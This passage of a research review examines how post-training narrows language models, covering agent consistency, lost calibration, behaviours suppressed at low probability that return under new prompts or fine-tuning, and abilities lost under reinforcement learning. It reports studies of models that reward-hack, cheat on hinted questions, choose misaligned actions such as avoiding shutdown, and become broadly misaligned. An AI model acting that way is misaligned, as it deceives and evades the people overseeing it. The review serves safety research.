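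These results don't show that narrowing caused the instability, because they compare post-trained models with each other and not with their base versions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and separates the variation within a wording from the variation across wordings. The base model's confidence was well calibrated on single wordings, and adding paraphrases improved its calibration little. The paper suggests that post-training may make a model overfit to the exact words of a prompt. These results are what we would expect if narrowing moved variation from within wordings to between them, but one pair of models from 2023 is weak evidence for a general rule.

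### Repeated agent tasks

Agents are models that take several steps and use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, to complete a task. A small difference at one step can change all the later steps, so an agent can be erratic even if its output at each step varies little.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-style tasks at a temperature of 1. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, at 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. Most differences in the details did no harm. The order of tools mattered more. The agents completed 90% of runs correctly where the order was most consistent, compared with 61% where it was least consistent.

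Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, collected 8,000 runs from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on 200 questions that required several searches. In 10 runs on the same question, a model took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model used at most two sequences and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning of error, although part of the accuracy gap exists because harder questions produce both more disagreement and more mistakes.

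Comparing runs gives no warning when a model makes the same mistake every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of the four models and also the most accurate, but 61% of its errors came on questions where its runs largely followed the same path. For Llama, the least consistent, the figure was 25%. Some of these "errors" were correct answers that the automatic grading failed to recognise, but the results still show a drawback of repeatability. However, a repeated error is easier for a developer to reproduce and fix once someone has found it.

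The problem persists in more recent models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and scored consistency as the average of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

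This score is another form of the identity, because $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$. An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs could score anywhere from 0.36, if it has an 80% chance on every task, to 1, if it always succeeds on four-fifths of tasks and always fails on the rest. With only five runs per task, the score slightly overstates consistency, so a task on which the agent succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues still found low scores for every model and little improvement over two years of releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

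### Behaviour that follows from stated rules

To test directly how predictable a model is, researchers could give people its written rules, ask them to forecast its behaviour on new prompts, and score the forecasts. Measuring how often the model obeys its rules is a rough substitute, since the rules are less useful for predicting a model that often breaks them.

In the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents verified customers' identities, charged the right amounts, avoided unauthorised changes and resisted attempts to get around company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were mild. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common failure. The tests covered only 26 tasks and relied on a language model to spot violations, but they suggest that an agent can become better at following rules while its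 success on a given task remains uncertain.

Even an obedient model is hard to predict where its rules leave room for interpretation. In Larsen's experiment, 89% of the requests involving copyrighted text fell below the threshold for stable behaviour, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harmful. The categories came from keyword matching and some were small, but Yagubyan found something similar in agents. When a request was ambiguous, the consistency of the details agents passed to tools fell from 0.72 to 0.52, a larger effect than the choice of model. For requests like these, clearer rules and instructions may improve predictability more than further narrowing would.

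### Losing the model's uncertainty

Narrowing can also hide a model's uncertainty, as Christiano's example suggests. If a model answers "yes" in 80% of samples, anyone who samples it repeatedly can see that it is unsure. The 80% is a reliable measure of confidence only if the model is calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute this to how base models are trained. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, and training on text should make such an easy improvement. To test this, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped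 them by meaning and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Over more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and style of answer, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident.

Training for reward removes the pressure to stay calibrated. Suppose that on a group of questions a model cannot tell apart, one answer is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. A calibrated model gives them in those proportions and is right in 58% of samples. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the tilted distribution at $\beta = 10$ puts more than 99% of its probability on the likelier answer. Accuracy rises to about 70%, as intended, but the model's probabilities now suggest near certainty in answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

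Calibration and variety can disappear at different stages of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. In Olmo 3, however, most of the loss of variety in meaning came from SFT. These results come from different models, but they fit the theory, since SFT still trains a model to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning also disturbs calibration, even in base models. On school mathematics problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

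The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which showed that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF than before. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that developers have since stopped publishing this comparison. It found no calibration results in the reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

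Outside researchers can still test models whose weights are public. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on multiple-choice questions. They measured the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right. The gap was about 6 percentage points for the base models, 19 for the post-trained models without their chat format and 22 with it, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The gap grew from 6 points to 11 in the largest Llama model, but from 6 to 42 in the smallest Gemma model.

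The loss would matter less if a model could state its confidence accurately, as Christiano wanted, but in the same experiments post-trained models were also worse calibrated than base models when asked how confident they were. They were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident, depending on how the researchers asked, in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Mehta found that agents' confidence ratings identified wrong answers little better than chance, while disagreement between runs did noticeably better.

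Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated than older ones when asked after a task how confident they were that they had succeeded. But calibration alone doesn't show which answers to distrust. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings don't help identify the failures. On the study's web research tasks, models had not clearly improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest models had become worse at it.

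Further training can restore some control over output frequencies. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that 12 models matched requested probabilities more closely after fine-tuning on simple mathematical distributions, including for distributions they had not seen in training. Producing randomness on request is a different skill from judging how likely an answer is to be right, so a model trained this way may still be far too confident in wrong answers.

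## Behaviours that survive training at low probability

Developers usually judge safety training by how rarely an unwanted behaviour appears afterwards. A very low rate can mean that the model can no longer produce the behaviour, or that it still can but rarely does. A suppressed behaviour is one that the base model showed and that post-training made unlikely but did not remove. It may reappear when something changes after testing, such as the number of users, the kind of prompt or the model's weights.

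### Why training does not reach zero

Suppose that a base model responds to a prompt with some harmful behaviour 1% of the time, and that the reward model scores this behaviour 0.8 lower than anything else the model might do. At $\beta = 10$, the tilt multiplies its probability by $e^{-8}$, or about 1/3,000. After rescaling, the probability is

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{-8}}{0.01\,e^{-8} + 0.99} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

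That is about 3.4 chances in a million. A tester who draws 1,000 samples has a 99.7% chance of never seeing the behaviour, but a service that answers such prompts ten million times a day would produce it about 34 times a day. Doubling the push to $e^{-16}$ makes the behaviour rarer, at about one in 900 million, but still possible.

The formula assumes that training runs to its optimum. Real training stops earlier, and its push against a behaviour weakens as the behaviour gets rarer. Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model itself samples, so a response that never comes up earns no penalty. Take the simplest possible policy, which chooses between a good and a bad response and has one adjustable number, the log-odds of the bad one. Without a KL penalty, the average update lowers the log-odds by an amount proportional to $p$, the probability of the bad response, as long as $p$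 is small. The probability itself then falls at a rate proportional to $p^2$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{p_t} = \frac{1}{p_0} + c\,t$$

Here $t$ counts the updates, and $c$ depends on the learning rate and the gap in reward. Reducing $p$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 adds 9,900 to $1/p$. Reducing it further to 1 in a million adds 990,000, so this second step takes 100 times as many updates.

Real models generalise, so penalising some responses also makes similar ones less likely, even if training never sampled them. But the direct signal soon runs out as the behaviour becomes rare. If a training run draws 100,000 responses and the behaviour has a probability of 3.4 in a million, there is a 71% chance that none of them shows it. SFT has a similar limit, because its push towards the target responses shrinks as they become likely. Removing the behaviour altogether would also improve the objective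 very little, raising the average reward by less than three millionths.

### Why unfamiliar prompts are suppressed less

The language model learns the tilt from a finite set of training prompts and has to generalise it to all others. It probably applies the full tilt to prompts that resemble the training data, but may apply only part of it, or none, to unfamiliar ones. The prompt also affects how likely the behaviour was before the tilt.

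| Prompt | Rate in the base model | Tilt | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 1% | $e^{-8}$ | 3.4 in a million |
| Partly similar | 1% | $e^{-2}$ | 0.14% |
| Too different for the tilt to carry over | 1% | none | 1% |
| Similar, but strongly invites the behaviour | 90% | $e^{-8}$ | 0.3% |

A few unfamiliar prompts can account for most occurrences of the behaviour. If the tilt fails to carry over to one prompt in 1,000 but works fully on the rest, those few prompts produce about three quarters of all occurrences. Testing without them would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of four and would not show that some prompts trigger the behaviour once in 100 responses.

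In the bottom row, the behaviour is still almost 900 times as likely as on an ordinary prompt, even with no failure to generalise. Training has cut its odds by the same factor of about 3,000, but they started much higher.

### Three levels of availability

A suppressed behaviour is *available by resampling* if repeating an ordinary prompt enough times produces it. The number of attempts needed depends on the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt shows the behaviour. If that probability is 3.4 in a million, a user would need about 295,000 attempts on average.

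It is *available by prompting* if ordinary prompts practically never produce it but some other prompt often does, with the weights unchanged.

A behaviour is *available by further training* if no practical prompt produces it but a little more training brings it back. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new behaviours, so a behaviour's return doesn't by itself show that it survived the original training. It probably did survive if it returns after much less training than a model without it would need, or after training on data that contain no examples of it.

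Any behaviour that users can get by resampling is already a problem for ordinary users. In Larsen's experiment, for example, models that complied with a harmful request at all typically did so within about two attempts. At the other extreme, testers have found harmful answers after 10,000 samples. The two remaining levels matter more for a behaviour as rare as the one in the example.

### Behaviours that return with a different prompt

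*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes such a case. A model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites this as evidence that later fine-tuning can fail to generalise beyond chat.

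The misbehaviour in this case came from reinforcement learning, not the base model, but it followed the pattern in the table. Safety training suppressed it on prompts similar to those used in training but left it in place elsewhere, so a developer who tested only in chat would have approved the model.

Wolf and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that this problem is unavoidable. Within their framework, they prove that if a model has any chance at all of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that makes it likely. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

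$$P = \alpha\, P_{\text{bad}} + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{good}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small after safety training. Each sentence in the prompt is evidence about which writer is at work, and by Bayes' rule the odds after reading a prompt $s$ are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}$$

If the bad writer starts with probability $\alpha$ and each sentence adds $\delta$ nats of evidence for it, it becomes the likely writer after about $\log(1/\alpha)/\delta$ sentences. When $\alpha$ is 3.4 in a million, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 12.6, so 13 sentences would be enough at one nat per sentence. Making the behaviour ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats, or two to three sentences. If the argument holds, making a behaviour rarer protects users who come across it by chance far better than it protects against someone who is looking for it.

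The proof makes three strong assumptions. The bad writer stays bad however the text continues, the two writers remain distinguishable so that evidence keeps accumulating, and the prompt can grow as long as necessary.

One objection is that the premise is too easy to satisfy, because language models give every string of tokens some positive probability. "Non-zero" therefore applies even to behaviours that nobody will ever see. The argument depends mainly on the assumptions about the two writers, and nobody has shown that they hold for a particular behaviour in a particular model. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the bad part may not stay bad as the text goes on.

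Post-training could also stop further evidence from making a behaviour more likely. A model can learn to treat a user's text as the user's words and not as a clue to its own character, or to recover after a bad start. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that anyone could find it, that it would fit in the model's context window or that it would get past filters outside the model. For these reasons, there may be behaviours that no practical prompt can elicit, but a developer can't assume that a behaviour is one of them just because it is rare.

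### What preference training changes inside a network

Preference training can make a behaviour much rarer while hardly changing the weights that produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

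To see what training had changed, they first looked for the parts of the original network that produce toxic text. Each layer adds many fixed vectors to the network's running internal state, scaling each one by how strongly the current state activates it. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Training barely changed the vectors. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. But tiny changes across the earlier layers had added up to a shift in the internal state, which now activated the toxic vectors less strongly.

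Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. As a check, they made a small direct change to the trained model's weights, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. They suspect that the KL penalty encourages this kind of bypass because it discourages large changes to what the model learned in pretraining.

The bypass was less simple in other models. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis with GPT-2 medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took each original model and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the newer models, so DPO did not work mainly by quietening these neurons. The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network.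 Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction.

Both studies found that the weights hardly changed, so training probably didn't erase what the base model had learned. But the second study's results make it doubtful that developers could remove the behaviour by deleting a few neurons. Neither study measured how much ordinary fine-tuning would bring the toxicity back. The size of the weight changes doesn't show this either, since light fine-tuning can also teach a model new behaviour through small changes.

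### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

If post-training only covers up what a model learned earlier, later fine-tuning might undo that post-training, even unintentionally. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency to revert elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. The program has limited capacity, so it fits large datasets at the expense of small ones. When the model is trained on new data, its fit to each old dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as much. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data and a model fitted to all of it at once, whereas real models are trained on the datasets in turn.

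In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples started best but declined fastest and ended up worst. The decline slowed after the initial drop, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models were approaching their pretraining behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

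The second round of data showed the bad behaviour directly, so the models may have learned it afresh as well as returned to it. But fresh learning alone doesn't easily explain why the models with more good training ended up worse, so the result is some evidence of elasticity.

Another of their experiments is weaker. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though on safety data the two losses could be as close as 0.2320 and 0.2327. The difference could come from the texts, since the two directions used different ones and more predictable text gives a lower loss whichever model is trained on it.

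Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, looked for the same drift with harmless data and did not find it. They mainly studied whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how an assistant later behaves. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems acted either badly or well in high-stakes situations. All four then went through the same SFT and DPO.

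The models answered questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents also covered.

| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | Post-trained, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless one |
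|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The effects of pretraining persisted through post-training. After identical post-training, the model whose pretraining included synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action about a quarter to a third as often as the model pretrained on ordinary web text. It chose the misaligned action slightly less often still on questions that the synthetic documents had not covered.

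Post-training made less difference than one might expect, and made the best base model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. This is another case in which training does little for prompts unlike those in its data.

The model trained on stories about misaligned AI improved the most and ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Learning to recognise bad behaviour early may make a model easier to train out of it. But when the researchers added the same kind of stories only near the end of base-model training, the rate of bad behaviour after post-training was about 47%, which was higher than with ordinary text. The timing evidently matters, but nobody has a good explanation of why.

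To test for drift, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 1.9 million conversations about Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The models' misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. The model with added stories of misaligned AI gives the strongest evidence, because post-training had lowered its rate from 51% to 27%, leaving plenty of room for it to rise again. The other models' rates had moved so little that a drift back would have been hard to see. The favourable pretraining gave no protection when the researchers fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful advice, which led to emergent misalignment.

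The two sets of results are compatible if suppressed behaviour returns quickly when new data reinforce it and slowly or not at all when they don't. But training on unrelated data can also remove a trait, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh found with a desirable one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. This model scored 77% on their 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, while a version trained on questions and answers with a similar message scored 40%. (The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison favoured them.) The advantage disappeared after instruction-tuning on 5,000 unrelated samples.

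The documents came to about 5 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million. This fits the idea that a model first loses what it learned from the smallest datasets. If so, later fine-tuning can erode whatever a developer added late and with little data, which often includes safety training, but it doesn't particularly favour bad behaviour.

### Which suppression methods last

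How a behaviour is suppressed also affects whether it returns. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave), suppressed the behaviour in several ways and then trained the models further.

Their first organism cheated on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a hint naming a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it, the model gave that answer. The exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted wrong answer with it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the rate rose from 26% before the bad training to 70% after.

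The researchers tried SFT on correct answers to questions with hints. They also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces the better ones. As described earlier, once the model rarely cheats, GRPO's samples rarely contain cheating to penalise. The researchers' own method, PEARL, addresses this by starting some responses with the saved opening of a response that cheated, then rewarding the model for recovering. The model therefore keeps practising in situations it would hardly ever reach by itself.

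They then trained the suppressed models either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or on 2,000 examples of the original cheating. The exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B were:

| Method | After suppression | After unrelated training | After training on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The middle column is the clearest evidence here that further training can elicit a behaviour, because the exploit rate roughly doubled even though the new data had nothing to do with the hints. The rate was still far below the model organism's 70% and the original model's 26%.

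Training the suppressed models on cheating brought back much more of it. In the original model, a dataset of 2,000 examples had raised the cheating rate from 26% to 70%. If the training settings were comparable, the suppressed models relearned the behaviour less readily than the original model had learned it, which suggests that suppression did more than hide the cheating.

No method was best in every case. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, plain SFT held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of cheating, perhaps because the SFT data targeted the hints so directly. GRPO alone failed in that model, leaving an exploit rate of 75%. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted responses less likely, left GPT-OSS-20B with an exploit rate of 45% and reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with hints to below 1%.

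The second organism had no single trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to many kinds of open-ended questions. With no hint to target, they had to use general safety data to correct it. SFT reduced the share of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. After a short round of SFT followed by GRPO, the same retraining raised the share from 3.2% to 6.3%. With PEARL in place of GRPO, it started at 1.0% and stayed below 2%. Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back after any of the three methods, and after SFT the rate fell.

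The model that graded these answers had also supplied the reward for GRPO and PEARL, which could have biased the grades in their favour. When He and colleagues used other models as judges, PEARL still had the lowest rates, but the rates themselves varied. For the model suppressed with SFT, the initial rate ranged from 4% to 12% depending on the judge.

Some of the PEARL models gave no misaligned answers in the main test, which sampled 100 responses to each of eight questions. Even if all 800 responses were independent, the true rate on those questions could be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence. That is more than 1,000 times the rate of 3.4 in a million in the earlier example, and the test provides even less evidence about other prompts.

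## When narrowing removes an ability instead of hiding it

Recent experiments show that training can leave a model unable to do something when directly instructed to, or in hundreds of attempts, even when nobody meant to remove the ability. Although suppressed behaviours often come back, these results are evidence against assuming that a post-trained model can still do everything its base model could, given the right prompt.

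### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues also designed their experiments on default collapse to test steerability. They used about 3,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday decisions, such as whether to defer to a team leader or defend one's own view. Each question has two reasonable answers, which fall on opposite sides of one of six cultural-value dimensions. They trained 12 copies of each model, one towards each side of each dimension. They held out all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

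Each steering prompt describes one side of a question as a principle and tells the model to answer by it. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for both sides. Llama 3.1 did so on 88% of test questions before training, on 27% after 48 training examples and on 0.9% at the end of SFT. By then it chose the trained side whichever principle it was given. Steerability fell just as severely on questions about work and family, topics that the training did not cover.

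A model can have a strong default without losing this much steerability. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the trained side dominated by default at every strength of training. After weaker training, at $\beta = 0.5$, the model could still take the other side on request, and steerability stayed above 80%. At $\beta = 20$, it fell below 25%.

The RLHF runs on Llama 3.1 also show that a model can strongly favour one side even when raters disagree. When a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, the model at $\beta = 1000$ still chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. The reward model had learned the majority's view as a general rule and applied it almost everywhere. With a 55/45 split, the model chose the majority's side on 70% of questions.

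Two other results make the loss look less complete. When Llama 3.1 answered in its own words after SFT, it could still argue for the side that training opposed. Its score for that side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance with the steering prompt. Much of the near-total failure is therefore specific to the multiple-choice format used in training. In the free-text answers of the RLHF models, steerability fell with the length of training but not with $\beta$. The most weakly optimised models ended up among the least steerable, so stronger optimisation doesn't always mean a greater loss.

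### "Can't" or "won't"

A model that doesn't follow a steering prompt may be unable to identify the answer that fits the requested view, or it may be able to identify that answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they described one side of a question to the model and asked which of two answers expressed it. They counted a question as recognised only if the model chose correctly for both sides. A steering failure on a recognised question suggests "won't", and one on an unrecognised question suggests "can't".

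Most steering failures occurred alongside recognition failures. The researchers then fine-tuned the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions with correct answers. This training included no steering prompts, yet steerability returned. The table gives averages over the 12 runs.

| Llama 3.1 on test questions | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
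| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers of both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The evidence that training removed the ability is weaker than these figures suggest. Both tests ask the model to pick one of two answers, so a model that strongly tended to pick the trained answer would fail both even if it kept the ability. The free-text results suggest such a tendency. Recognition also isn't necessary for steering, because before training the model could be steered on at least 12% of questions where it failed the recognition test. In a second experiment, on American survey questions about politics, training towards one group's views raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

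Most of the recovery took only a small number of updates, so the model must have kept much of what it needed to represent the other side. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may have helped the improvement carry over. There were also side effects in two of the 12 runs. The default dropped to 35% in one, and only 21% of free-text answers were valid in the other.

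Before the recovery, a tester who gave the model direct instructions on these multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the ability was gone. A little further training brought it back. Nobody tried long or adversarial prompts on these models, but some of those might have elicited the ability without training.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the default from collapsing. The developer sets a target $q$ for how often each perspective $s$ should appear, and training pays a penalty for departing from it. If $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ gives the frequencies that ordinary RLHF would produce, the best policy has frequencies

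$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. If RLHF would give one view 98% of the time and the target is an even split, $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the odds from 49 to 1 to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Within each view, the relative probabilities of responses stay as RLHF would have set them. A practical version, in which a language model judges the stance of each response, moved defaults towards their targets in two preliminary tests. Whether it also protects steerability is unknown.

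### Reinforcement learning that settles on one style

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same narrowing affects tasks that, unlike questions of cultural values, have right answers. They trained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in the pretraining data, which included three sets of worked mathematics problems with recognisable formats, two written as computer code and one in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers.

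Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost all its solutions in one of the code formats. Its accuracy rose most during this switch, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end of training. With a stronger KL penalty, the model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language and reached similar accuracy without this decline.

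The surviving format was usually, but not always, the most accurate one. In one mixture, 62% of the base model's solutions used one code format and 28% used another, and training settled on the rarer, more accurate one. When the pretraining data contained twice as much of the more common format, training settled on that one instead, and overall accuracy dropped. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to produce solutions in ordinary language. The reward did not directly favor any format, so which one survived depended on the starting model.

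Zhao and colleagues counted the formats in sampled solutions, but they did not ask the models to write in a lost format or retrain them to do so. The small fall over 64 attempts also suggests that most problems remained solvable. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that training erases the other learned styles, though it is strong evidence that training amplifies one style over the others.

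### What a model can solve in many attempts

Repeated sampling gives a more direct test of lost ability. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

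*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards solved more problems than their base models when allowed few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed many. The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model performed at different stages of training, tested on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on.

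| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 competition at least once, and the trained model solved 19. The base model had also solved all 19 of those. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. A manual check of 25 very hard school problems that the base model solved found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

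Lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which conflicts with what Zhao and colleagues saw.

Whether an ability counts as lost depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it can solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition almost nothing is lost, since no response has a probability of exactly zero, but an ability that needs a billion attempts is gone for most purposes.

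### Why abilities disappear without a penalty

The tilted distribution makes correct solutions more likely, so it doesn't explain why a model would lose them. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimum at $\beta = 10$ solves it more than 99% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, therefore attributes the loss to the finite number of samples used in training. With eight attempts per update and a 1% success rate, all eight fail 92% of the time. They then earn the same reward, so the problem contributes almost nothing to the update. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the weights that all problems share, which can make the rare solution even less likely before training reinforces it.

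Zhou tested this with a method that trains normally on problems the base model sometimes solves and, on the rest, keeps the model close to its base distribution. Across three training runs, the method achieved higher single-attempt accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning and solved more problems at least once in many attempts. If the explanation is right, training can remove an ability because it was rare, even if training never penalised it.

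Other researchers dispute the broader claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model never fully succeeded on a family of problems in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. They describe an early discovery phase, when the range of problems the model can solve grows, followed by a long phase of sharpening within that range.

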